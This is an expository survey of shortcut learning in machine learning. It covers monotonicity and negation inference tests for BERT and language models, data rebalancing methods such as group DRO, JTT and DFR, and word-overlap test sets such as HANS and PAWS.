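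One reason for the shortage is how people wrote the data. Crowd workers read a premise and made up a hypothesis freely, which gave them little reason to construct a logically awkward one. Yanaka and colleagues also suspect that some valid inferences are too odd for people to draw. Their example is the step from "I saw a dog" to "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes". (Strictly, this is an upward inference, since "a dog or a cat" is more general than "a dog", but adding irrelevant detail in a downward context is odd in the same way.)

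Downward meanings don't seem to be unusually hard for networks to learn. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes experiments by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which a small network learned when quantifiers are true. The network learned both the upward "at least 4" and the downward "at most 3" faster than the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2". Learning when a phrase is true is simpler than drawing inferences from it, so the experiments can't rule out that downward inference is harder. But they make the skew in the data a more likely explanation than the meaning of the words.

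### How models did on both directions

To test the two directions separately, Yanaka and colleagues built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED). They took sentences from the annotated Parallel Meaning Bank and used a grammatical parser and a second program to mark each phrase as upward or downward. Then 128 crowd workers made marked phrases more specific by adding a modifier, adding a phrase with "and", or choosing a narrower word, which produced 15,339 pairs. The correct answers follow from logic, because a more specific hypothesis is entailed only when the changed phrase is in a downward position.

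A different group of workers then judged the pairs, three to each pair. The team kept the 3,354 pairs on which all three agreed with the calculated answer. Where possible, it also swapped premise and hypothesis to make a second pair with the opposite answer. This gave 4,068 pairs, to which the team added 1,314 from linguistics publications and two small existing test sets. MED contains 5,382 pairs in all: 1,820 upward, 3,270 downward and 292 non-monotone. Because of the filtering, most of the test consists of inferences that people find clear. The judges agreed unanimously with the calculated answer for 28% of the downward pairs and 15% of the upward ones, so downward inferences were hardly beyond them. (At that stage the right answer was always "follows" for downward pairs and "doesn't follow" for upward ones, so a general tendency to answer "follows" could also explain the difference.)

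The team tested five kinds of model, most of them trained on SNLI, an earlier collection of the same type as MultiNLI.

| Model | Training data | Upward accuracy | Downward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1% | 46.8% |
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5% | 57.6% |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 66.1% | 42.1% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% |

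BERT trained on MultiNLI was the best model on upward cases and the worst on downward ones, where it scored 22.8%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, and answering "follows" every time would have scored 63.3%. BERT scored far below chance because it mostly gave the answer that would have been right in an upward context.

A model that ignored the operators and considered only whether the new phrase is more general or more specific would lose on one direction roughly what it gained on the other. Given the numbers of right answers in MED, its upward and downward accuracies would add up to between 98 and 102, while a perfect model's would add up to 200. This comparison is rough, because the upward and downward sentences differ in other ways too. BERT trained on MultiNLI totals 105.5, and the highest total in the table is ESIM's, at 116.3, so none of the six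 models seems to have made much use of the operators.

Of these models, KIM is the most informative about whether outside knowledge helps, because it uses a lexical knowledge base, a store of relations between words. ESIM had the same training data but no knowledge base. KIM scored about eight points higher than ESIM on upward cases and 15 points lower on downward ones. One comparison between two models can't establish the cause, but a plausible explanation is that the knowledge base led KIM to apply the dominant pattern to more word pairs, and so to make more mistakes where the pattern fails. The knowledge base can supply the fact that a spectator is a kind of person, but not the fact that "every" reverses the direction of the inference.

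### Adding generated counterexamples

If the failure comes from a lack of downward examples, adding some should correct it. *HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) generated them automatically, again from the Parallel Meaning Bank. A program found sentences with a suitable operator, located the phrases that the operator governs and calculated their direction, allowing for one downward context inside another. The program then replaced a word with a broader or narrower one from WordNet, a database of word meanings, or dropped a modifier or part of a phrase joined by "and" or "or". It used the calculated direction to label the pair formed by the original and edited sentences, then swapped the two sentences to make a second pair.

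The resulting dataset has about 36,000 pairs, including 21,192 downward and 7,784 upward ones, so it is skewed in the opposite direction from MultiNLI. The team read 500 pairs and found 146 of them unnatural, such as the inference from "You have no driving happening" to "You have no driving experience", but kept these pairs in the training data.

Adding HELP to MultiNLI raised BERT's overall accuracy on MED from 44.7% to 71.6%. Downward accuracy more than tripled, and upward accuracy fell by less than seven points. These totals combine gains and losses within each category.

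| Kind of case in MED | BERT, MultiNLI only | BERT, MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|
| All upward | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| All downward | 22.8% | 70.3% |
| Upward, with "and" | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Upward, with "or" | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| Downward, with "and" | 24.5% | 40.6% |
| Downward, with "or" | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Upward, inside two downward contexts | 74.2% | 28.7% |

The cases with "and" and "or" show more clearly what BERT had learned from MultiNLI. Dropping a modifier or an "and" phrase makes a description shorter and more general, while dropping an "or" phrase makes it shorter but more specific. "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" entails "Not many campers have caught a cold", which is a downward inference to a shorter sentence. "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", which is an upward inference to a longer one. A model that predicted entailment whenever the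 description became more general would do well on upward cases and badly on downward ones, with either word. A model that predicted entailment whenever the sentence became shorter would do well on upward "and" and downward "or" but badly on the other two, which closely matches BERT's original scores.

The dominant pattern was therefore probably closer to "a shorter sentence follows from a longer one" than to the logical version. It resembles the shortcut of counting the words two sentences share. The high score on downward cases with "or" did not show that BERT could handle downward contexts, and its fall to 40.6% partly reflects the loss of a chance match between the pattern and the right answer.

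The pattern is similar for cases inside two downward contexts. From "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" it follows that every cook who is not a man ran. The two reversals cancel, so a model that ignores both still gets the right answer. After training with HELP, BERT got less than a third of these 240 cases right. It had evidently begun to react to downward operators but did not apply the second reversal. "If" also creates a downward context in its own clause. HELP was generated partly from sentences with "if", "when" and "unless", but training with it raised BERT's accuracy on downward conditionals only from 15.8% to 20.0%.

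### Has the model learned the rule?

Yanaka and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends solely on which direction is in the majority in the training data. Their main evidence comes from training BERT on HELP examples without MultiNLI. As the number of upward-only training examples rose from 50 to 5,000, BERT got steadily better at upward inference and worse at downward inference. Training only on downward examples had the opposite effect. This is unsurprising, because examples that all go in one direction fit both the full rule and its one-directional version, just as pictures of only indoor cats fit both a rule based on the cat's shape and one based on the setting.

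Mixed training sets are a fairer test, because they contain counterexamples to either pattern. The total stayed at 5,000 pairs while the proportions of upward and downward examples varied. Once downward examples made up more than half, BERT did better on downward inferences than on upward ones, and its upward accuracy kept falling as the share of downward examples grew. A model that had learned the role of the operators should have been much less sensitive to the proportions, so the downward examples seem to have replaced one dominant pattern with the opposite one.

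The team also looked at 394 problems that every model got wrong, of which 148 were downward inferences involving "few". Adding "a" reverses the direction of inference, because "few" is downward and "a few" is upward. The team changed "few" to "a few" in one version of these 148 problems and removed "few" in another. BERT gave the same answers each time, so it apparently did not use the word that determined the correct answer. But these problems were among the hardest in the test, so the results may exaggerate how little BERT used operators in general.

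Other evidence suggests that BERT did more than exchange one pattern for the other when it was trained on MultiNLI and HELP together. If it had only reversed its answers, its upward accuracy would have collapsed. Instead, its upward and downward accuracies add up to 146, well above the 98 to 102 that a model ignoring the operators could reach, so it must have been using something in the sentences that separates upward from downward contexts. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI acted as a buffer because it is large enough to preserve the upward pattern when HELP is added. That explains why upward accuracy survived, but not how BERT gave different answers in the two kinds of context.

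The gains extended beyond sentences like those in HELP. On MED problems from linguistics publications, downward accuracy rose from 33.8% to 69.5%, although upward accuracy fell by nearly 14 points. In the HELP paper, Yanaka and colleagues also tested BERT on the GLUE diagnostic set, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for guesses and −1 for complete reversal. BERT's downward score rose from −0.675 to 0.298, and its upward score rose from 0.504 to 0.670. The GLUE set had only 30 problems in each direction, so the larger upward sample in MED, where accuracy fell, deserves more weight. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only 0.2 points.

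The type of added data evidently matters more than its quantity. The same team tried a generated set of 500,000 pairs with several quantifiers per sentence and no word replacements. It raised the downward score on the GLUE test only to −0.493 and lowered the MultiNLI score by more than six points. Even with HELP, every model still misjudged certain inferences, such as the step from "He is either in London or in Paris" to "He is in London", although about 21,000 of HELP's pairs were of the relevant kind. The team suspected that more data of the same sort would not correct these mistakes.

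A network designed to use grammar did better. Chen (2021), in *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning*, built a model that combines words in the order given by a sentence's parse tree, so that an operator and the phrase it governs meet at a definite point. Trained on HELP alone, it scored 55.7% on upward cases and 72.6% on downward ones. Adding a fifth of MultiNLI raised these scores to 81.4% and 74.5%. Upward accuracy rose by 26 points at no cost to downward accuracy, so a gain in one direction doesn't have to come out of the other. When Chen trained a version with an ordinary sequential network in place of the tree on HELP alone, it scored 36.6% and 65.5%, a total of about 102, which is what a model that ignored the operators would get. (Chen also claims that the tree network resists a skew towards upward examples, based on its results after training on MultiNLI alone.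 Those four figures are identical to the ones for a different network with different training data, so at least one set is probably a mistake.)

But the tree network's success didn't carry over to a separate collection of problems called Semantic Fragments. Without further training, it scored 46.0% on the simple monotonicity problems and 63.0% on the hard ones, with two possible answers for each. After Chen added examples of the simple problems to the training data, it scored 97.8% on the simple problems and 74.8% on the hard ones, and its accuracy on MED rose to 81.5%. A model that had learned the general rule from HELP and MultiNLI shouldn't have needed those examples.

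BERT probably ended up somewhere between the two possibilities. The results would make sense if it had learned that certain familiar words, such as "no" and "not", usually reverse the answer. This would separate most upward sentences from most downward ones and raise the total well above 100. It would also fail when two reversals cancel, or when BERT doesn't treat the operator as a reversal, as with "few" or "if". This pattern would be right in many more cases than the original one, though it would still differ from the rule.

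### Language models in 2025 and 2026

These results concern models that are now several generations old. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) reports that early large language models also had moderate to low performance on a group of simple inferences that included monotonicity. Those models and later ones mostly aren't trained on MultiNLI-style pairs alone, so they don't pick up MultiNLI's skew as directly.

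*GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest newer figures, including later results for models trained to reason at length before answering. On HELP, with no examples provided, GPT-4 scored 46.0%, DeepSeek R1 62.1%, QwQ-32B 61.5% and o1 mini 63.7%. QwQ-32B averaged 79.0% over all twelve datasets, so monotonicity was still a relative weakness for it. These scores need some caution, because more than a quarter of the sampled HELP pairs were unnatural, and stronger models have appeared since. The scores also combine the two directions, so 62% could come from a model that is good at upward inference and poor at downward inference, or from one that is mediocre at both. Recent evaluations seldom report the directions separately, so the question MED was built to answer remains open for the newest systems.

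Results on related tasks depend heavily on the model. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, arguments built from words like "all", "some" and "no". Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged validity with more than 95% accuracy, whether or not the conclusion was believable. Five scored below 70%, and the weakest, a model with a billion parameters, scored 51.9%, close to chance. Since many syllogisms amount to one or two monotonicity steps, the top scores suggest that good models can handle downward positions in short formal arguments.

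In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested how models reason about negation. They gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim about the same or another event was true, false or undecided. If the events differ, the claim is undecided. If they match, the answer is found by multiplying the signs of the two sentences, with +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A product of +1 means true and −1 means false, so two negations cancel. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, largely followed this rule, with accuracies of 98.9% and 89.4% respectively when two irrelevant statements were added.

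Doan and colleagues then copied part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changed as the rule predicts. In Qwen3-8B, the answer changed as predicted in at least 88% of cases when they copied the sign of the claim, and in at least 70% when they copied the sign of the original statement. This is better evidence of a learned rule than accuracy alone. But four of the seven models tested scored below 60% when the events didn't match. The main experiments used only short sentences with proper names and "did not", though the internal representations they identified also carried over to other forms of negation and, in part, to a subset of MultiNLI. The study doesn't test whether a model can work out which phrases in a longer sentence become downward.

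Some small models still struggle to find the part of a sentence that an operator governs. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, showed Qwen3-4B ten examples and asked it to identify the words that a negation affects. It was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the words, and 32.6% of the time when it had to give only the last of them. Some of that gap may come from trouble with the instructions, since the correct answer to the first question contains the answer to the second. In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025), which tests whether a later phrase can refer back to something under a negation, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B treated single negation as more like a plain statement than double negation, the reverse of what people do. This may be related to BERT's failure inside two downward contexts, though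 the task is different.

A model may also contain the right procedure and still answer by a shortcut. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found components in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that process negation correctly, even though open models like these often answer questions about negation wrongly. The errors came from late-layer attention that favoured simple shortcuts, and disabling the modules responsible greatly improved accuracy.

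## Rebalancing the data already in hand

The polynomial classifiers and BERT both improved when researchers generated counterexamples, whose correct labels followed from symmetry or logic. Researchers can't generate new photographs of blond men this way, but they can always change how much each existing example counts in training. Reweighting takes little effort, so outside data is worth collecting only if it works better.

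### Subsampling and reweighting

Take 1,000 examples of the two-feature task in which the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time and the core feature 90%. Sorted by label and shortcut, they form two groups of 475 that fit the dominant pattern and two groups of 25 counterexamples. *Subsampling* discards examples until every group has 25. *Reweighting* keeps all 1,000 and multiplies each example's loss by

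w = n / (4 × n_g)

where n is the number of examples, n_g is the size of the example's group and 4 is the number of groups. An example from a large group then counts 0.53 times and a counterexample 10 times, or 19 times as much.

Either way, the shortcut now matches the label only half the time, so its weight in the best rule drops from 2.94 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The core feature keeps its weight of 2.20 because its errors are independent of the shortcut's. The new rule follows the core feature and is right 90% of the time in every group. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, but average accuracy on data with the original proportions falls from 95% to 90%, so balancing doubles the errors of a model used only on such data.

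In this example, the best rule uses the core feature once the shortcut's accuracy falls below 90%. Counting each counterexample 2.2 times is enough to bring it below that level, so the data doesn't need to be exactly balanced.

Weighting usually has less effect in a large network, because the network can memorise the counterexamples. The losses on those examples are then close to zero, so multiplying them by 10 changes little. *Oversampling*, which repeats the rare examples, has the same weakness. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a variant of Waterbirds with 9,000 training images. Worst-group accuracy was 37.6% with the original data and 36.6% after oversampling to equal group sizes.

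### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group size is only a rough guide to which examples need more weight, since a small group can be easy and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the losses instead. It looks for the model f whose worst group has the lowest average loss:

minimise over f: max over g of L_g(f), where L_g(f) = (1/n_g) × (sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over group g)

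Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the version that Sagawa and colleagues introduced, which trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with higher past losses. In its standard form, each group has a weight q_g, and every step makes two updates:

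1. q_g ← q_g × exp(η × L_g), after which all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.
2. The model takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + …

Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25. Three have a loss of 0.1, and the fourth has a loss of 2. With η = 0.1, the fourth group's weight rises to 0.29 after one step and would reach 0.69 after ten if the losses stayed the same.

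In the two-feature example, group DRO produces the same rule as balancing. Any weight on the shortcut, positive or negative, raises the loss of two of the four groups, so the worst-group loss is lowest when that weight is zero.

Group DRO doesn't prevent memorisation either, so Sagawa and colleagues combined it with a strong penalty on large weights and with early stopping. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant set by the user, because performance on small groups tends to carry over less well to new data. This term is seven times as large for a group of 8 as for a group of 392.

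### Methods that need fewer group labels

Subsampling, reweighting and group DRO all require a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this requirement by using one model's mistakes to estimate which examples need more weight. It first trains a fairly weak model in the ordinary way, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In the two-feature example, the first model follows the shortcut, so its mistakes are exactly the counterexamples, and weighting them by a factor of 19 restores balance. If the first model trains long enough to memorise the counterexamples, its mistakes no longer identify them.

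Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs group labels for only a small set of examples. A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them to reach an answer. DFR keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last layer on a set with equally many examples from each group, preferably ones the network hasn't trained on. Delzer and Bender report that DFR's inventors nearly matched group DRO's results using a set a quarter the size of the training data.

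| Method | Group labels used in training | Group labels usually used in tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling, reweighting | All training examples | Validation examples |
| Group DRO | All training examples | Validation examples |
| Just Train Twice | None | Validation examples |
| Deep feature reweighting | The balanced set only | Validation examples |

(Validation examples are labelled data set aside for choosing settings, such as the learning rate or the moment to stop.)

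DFR can work only if a network trained on skewed data still computes the core feature but gives it too little weight, and there is good evidence that many networks do. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) froze the earlier layers of ordinarily trained networks and learned a small correction to the output, giving more weight to examples where the network had assigned the true label a low probability. Worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA, where average accuracy stayed at about 95%. The features never changed, so they must already have contained the information behind these gains.

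Those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the useful features may have come from outside data. Delzer and Bender trained their networks from random weights. On one of their datasets, microscope images of ovarian follicles, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, which suggests that networks can learn core features from skewed data without pretraining. The test set has only about 150 images, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

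If a network's features can be good while its answers are bad, its worst-group accuracy before its last layer is retrained is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *ProME* about choosing among the versions of a network saved during training. They retrain each version's last layer before comparing them.

### A test with eight counterexamples per group

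Delzer and Bender wanted to know how these methods do when data is scarce, as it often is in medicine. They used five image tasks:

- Squares: whether a small square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut.
- Smiling: whether a person in CelebA is smiling, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut.
- Blond: hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut.
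- Camelyon17: whether tissue contains cancer, with a colour cast that differs between two hospitals as the shortcut.
- Follicles: whether a follicle has begun to grow, with its size as the shortcut.

For the first four, they built training sets of 800 images. In the *symmetric* version, the shortcut matches the label for 98% of each class, which leaves two groups with only 8 images each. In the *asymmetric* version, the shortcut is uninformative in one class and matches the label for 98% of the other, so only one group has 8 images. They kept the natural proportions of Follicles, whose smallest group had 93 training images.

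The comparison also included two methods that work on a network's internal features. Both use group labels to find the direction in which the features shift when the shortcut changes. P-ClArC removes that direction from the features, while RR-ClArC retrains the network and penalizes sensitivity to it. The table gives worst-group accuracy when all methods had correct group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
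|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
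| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Average worst-group accuracy over the nine rows rises from 22% to 36% with DFR, 48% with group DRO and P-ClArC, and 61% with RR-ClArC. Rebalancing helps even with very few counterexamples, but accuracy stays far below the 90% in the worked example, which assumed unlimited data.

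The set-up probably understates how well DFR and group DRO can perform. To treat all methods alike, Delzer and Bender gave DFR no fresh images, so it retrained the last layer on a balanced set of 32 images from the original training set. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. The exception was Follicles, where the network initially classified 81.6% of the balanced set correctly and DFR achieved the best worst-group accuracy in the table. Group DRO was similarly handicapped because it started from a network that had already fitted its data, whereas engineers normally use it from the beginning of training.

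A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, averaged 63%. It generates altered versions of the training images, which a teacher then labels. In these experiments, the teacher was a model trained on a balanced version of the data, in place of a human expert, so the method used outside knowledge that the others did not.

The assumption that group labels are correct was optimistic. Delzer and Bender also tried to produce the labels automatically by making a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each of the network's answers and clustering similar heatmaps. For Squares, the labels were almost perfect. For the symmetric Smiling data, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. For Blond, the procedure failed completely and often sorted the images by background colour.

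### How much balance is enough

If group labels and extra examples are expensive, it matters which groups need them. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured digits. They made 11 versions of each dataset, raising one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total size the same. Members of a subgroup share an attribute, such as age, but not a label, so these experiments are mainly about rare kinds of input rather than shortcuts.

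The effect of a subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data on accuracy for that subgroup varied widely. On chest X-rays of older patients, accuracy was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. On skin images from one source, accuracy was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data contained no images from that source. Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations: that the subgroup was rare in the earlier training data, that the model initially did badly on it, and that its labels were imbalanced. None consistently predicted which subgroups would benefit from a larger share.

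Their own explanation is that a subgroup needs its own examples if the model represents it differently from the rest. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose that, among examples with the same label, the features of two subgroups differ by at most ε. If two models share these features and differ only in the subgroup shares used to train the last layer, then for each subgroup a

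|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

where Acc₁ and Acc₂ are the models' overall accuracies. With ε = 0.05 and equal overall accuracy, changing the shares can move a subgroup's accuracy by at most 10 points. The bound is loose. In the task of telling odd digits from even ones, the distance between high and low digits was 0.17, which would allow a difference of 34 points.

The experiments support the explanation better than the bound does. Greater distance correlated with greater sensitivity to the subgroup's share, including when the team fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch (correlations of 0.33 to 0.93). In two large radiology models, balancing by type of image raised subgroup accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect, as expected from the distances. The team also trained a model to represent subgroups more alike, but its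 sensitivity fell only from 0.01 to 0.00, which is too small a change to establish that distance causes sensitivity.

Pan and colleagues examined balance in data that does contain shortcuts. They varied three quantities: the share of positive labels, and the share of examples in each class for which the second attribute matches the label. With seven values for each, they had 343 mixtures per dataset, and they trained a model on every one, for two sets of composite images, a subset of CelebA and a set of online comments. In all four cases, many unbalanced mixtures did about as well on a balanced test as the balanced one, and some did better. (Some of those that did better were probably lucky, since the best of 343 results will look good partly by chance.)

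In their theoretical version, the core feature and the shortcut are equally easy to read and vary continuously. Training on balanced data then gives 92.1% accuracy on a balanced test, and a tenth of all mixtures give at least 91.8%. The reason is similar to the one in the two-feature example, where the best rule is the same for any share of counterexamples between 10% and 90%.

Pan and colleagues use this theory to calculate which change to a mixture would raise balanced-test accuracy fastest, and that change isn't always towards balance. On the Waterbirds variant, oversampling towards the calculated mixture gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 36.6% for oversampling to equal sizes. Subsampling towards a calculated mixture gave 84.8%, which fits the idea that models mostly memorise repeated examples. The team chose this starting mixture because the theory predicted a large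 advantage there, so the gain is not typical. They also used unbalanced sets for DFR on Waterbirds and CelebA, and report that worst-group accuracy held up, having been 87.5% on CelebA with the usual set.

### Groups with no examples

All of these methods redistribute weight among existing examples. If every cat in the data is indoors and every dog outdoors, the setting predicts the label perfectly however the examples are weighted, so reweighting can't reveal that the setting is a shortcut. Delzer and Bender point out that DFR and group DRO can't be used when a group is empty.

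If only one group is empty, weighting can sometimes still help. Suppose the data has indoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs, but no outdoor cats. Giving the outdoor dogs a weight of zero breaks the link between setting and label. But the model then trains only on indoor photographs, so whether it recognises a cat outdoors depends on how well the shapes it learned indoors carry over.

This happened with the X-rays of older patients, on which the model did no worse when the fine-tuning data contained none. But that model had already seen older patients in its first round of training. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch without a subgroup, accuracy on that subgroup fell further when the models represented it more separately from other patients.

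When a dataset contains several shortcuts at once, some groups will almost inevitably be empty. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) introduced Biased MNIST to test this situation. Each image is a grid of nine cells with a digit in one of them, and seven other properties, including the digit's colour, its position and the texture, are linked to the digit. The test set removes these links. Even if each property is recorded only as matching the digit or not, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations for each of the ten digits, or 1,280 groups. If each property independently matched in 95% of the training images, fewer than one image in a billion would have none of the seven matching.

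Correcting for one shortcut can also leave another in place. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) tested several methods on digits with one colour on the left and another on the right, both linked to the label. All but one of the methods were more accurate when only the left colour followed this link than when only the right colour did, so they still relied more on the left.

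### Can anyone tune these methods without group labels?

JTT trains without group labels, but researchers usually need them to choose its settings, such as the amount of extra weight. They pick the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation examples, even though they have often presented JTT as a method for people without group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues reran JTT and their own method, MARLA (the output correction described above), with settings chosen by the accuracy of the worse class, which requires only ordinary labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

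| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT, no group labels | JTT, tuned with group labels | MARLA, no group labels | MARLA, tuned with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 86.7% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 72.6% | 69.7% | 69.6% |

CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. When tuned without group labels, JTT did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets, and much worse on records of heart patients (67.2% against 93.3% for ordinary training). The figures for JTT tuned with group labels come from its original paper, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap between JTT with and without them. MARLA lost very little without group labels, which suggests that their absence hurts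 some methods more than others, although MARLA's inventors ran these tests themselves.

There is reason to doubt that any method can work without group labels in general. In the two-feature example, the shortcut rule scores 95% on both classes and the core rule scores 90% on both, so choosing by average accuracy or by accuracy on the worse class would always select the shortcut rule. The labels and features alone don't show that the 95% link will break and the 90% link will hold, so someone has to supply that information or build in an assumption. MARLA assumes that a model will fail on the cases where it gives the true label a low probability, which seems to be true of the standard benchmarks. Wang and colleagues avoid group labels for training examples but still use them for validation.

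Labeling some groups does not guarantee better accuracy for the others. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, for at least one choice of omitted group, group DRO either allows no improvement over ordinary training or has a solution that is worse for that group. The proof shows only that harm is possible, and in their test on CivilComments, group DRO did better than ordinary training. With labels for a single identity mentioned in the comments, its worst-group accuracy over all identities was 63% to 67%, compared with 48% for ordinary training.

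Even complete group labels are of limited use when the validation set is tiny. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the validation set had two images from each small group, so measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right 40% of the time has a 16% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such models with independent errors, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets both right. The results were correspondingly erratic. On the symmetric Smiling data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with the faulty automatic ones.

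## Related tasks and the rare counterexamples

Reweighting makes each counterexample count for more in the loss. Training a model on related tasks at the same time might instead help it learn more from each counterexample. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tried this on two language tasks. The additional training often helped, but most of the benefit they traced depended on a few hundred counterexamples already in the target dataset.

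### How multi-task learning works

In *multi-task learning*, one model trains on several labelled datasets at once. The datasets share the layers that compute features, which gives them a shared representation, but each dataset has its own small output layer. With K datasets, training minimises

L₁(θ, w₁) + L₂(θ, w₂) + … + L_K(θ, w_K)

where L_k is the average loss on dataset k, θ stands for the shared weights and w_k for the weights of that dataset's output layer. The shared weights learn from every dataset, but each output layer learns only from its own.

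A model trained on one dataset must use it to learn both how to represent the input and how to answer. Related tasks provide more data for learning the representation, so the output layer may need fewer examples of each kind. For instance, a model that detects paraphrases could learn from inference data to represent who did what to whom. A few counterexamples might then be enough to teach it that who did what to whom affects whether two questions mean the same thing.

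### Two tests of word overlap

The shortcut in both tasks is word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The same assumption gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS around three versions of this assumption:

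- Lexical overlap: the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, as in the example above.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

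For each version, they wrote five sentence templates where the assumption is right and five where it is wrong, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Half of the 30,000 pairs are therefore entailments, and a model that always relies on word overlap scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with about as many errors on entailments as on non-entailments. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI got nearly all the entailments right but, in most cases, fewer than 10% of the non-entailments. BERT got every pair with subject and object swapped wrong ("The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge"), although other tests suggest that it can distinguish subjects from objects. It seems that BERT had the relevant information but didn't learn to use it from MultiNLI.

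*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is the corresponding test for paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues built it from Wikipedia sentences and Quora Question Pairs, a large collection of question pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing. They swapped words within a sentence, used a language model to keep only fluent results, and had five people judge each pair. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but are not paraphrases. For Wikipedia, they also made pairs by translating sentences into German and back, which mostly gave true paraphrases.

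BERT scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora questions and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from them. Only about 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a model that relied entirely on word overlap would call them all paraphrases and score about 31%. A model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%.

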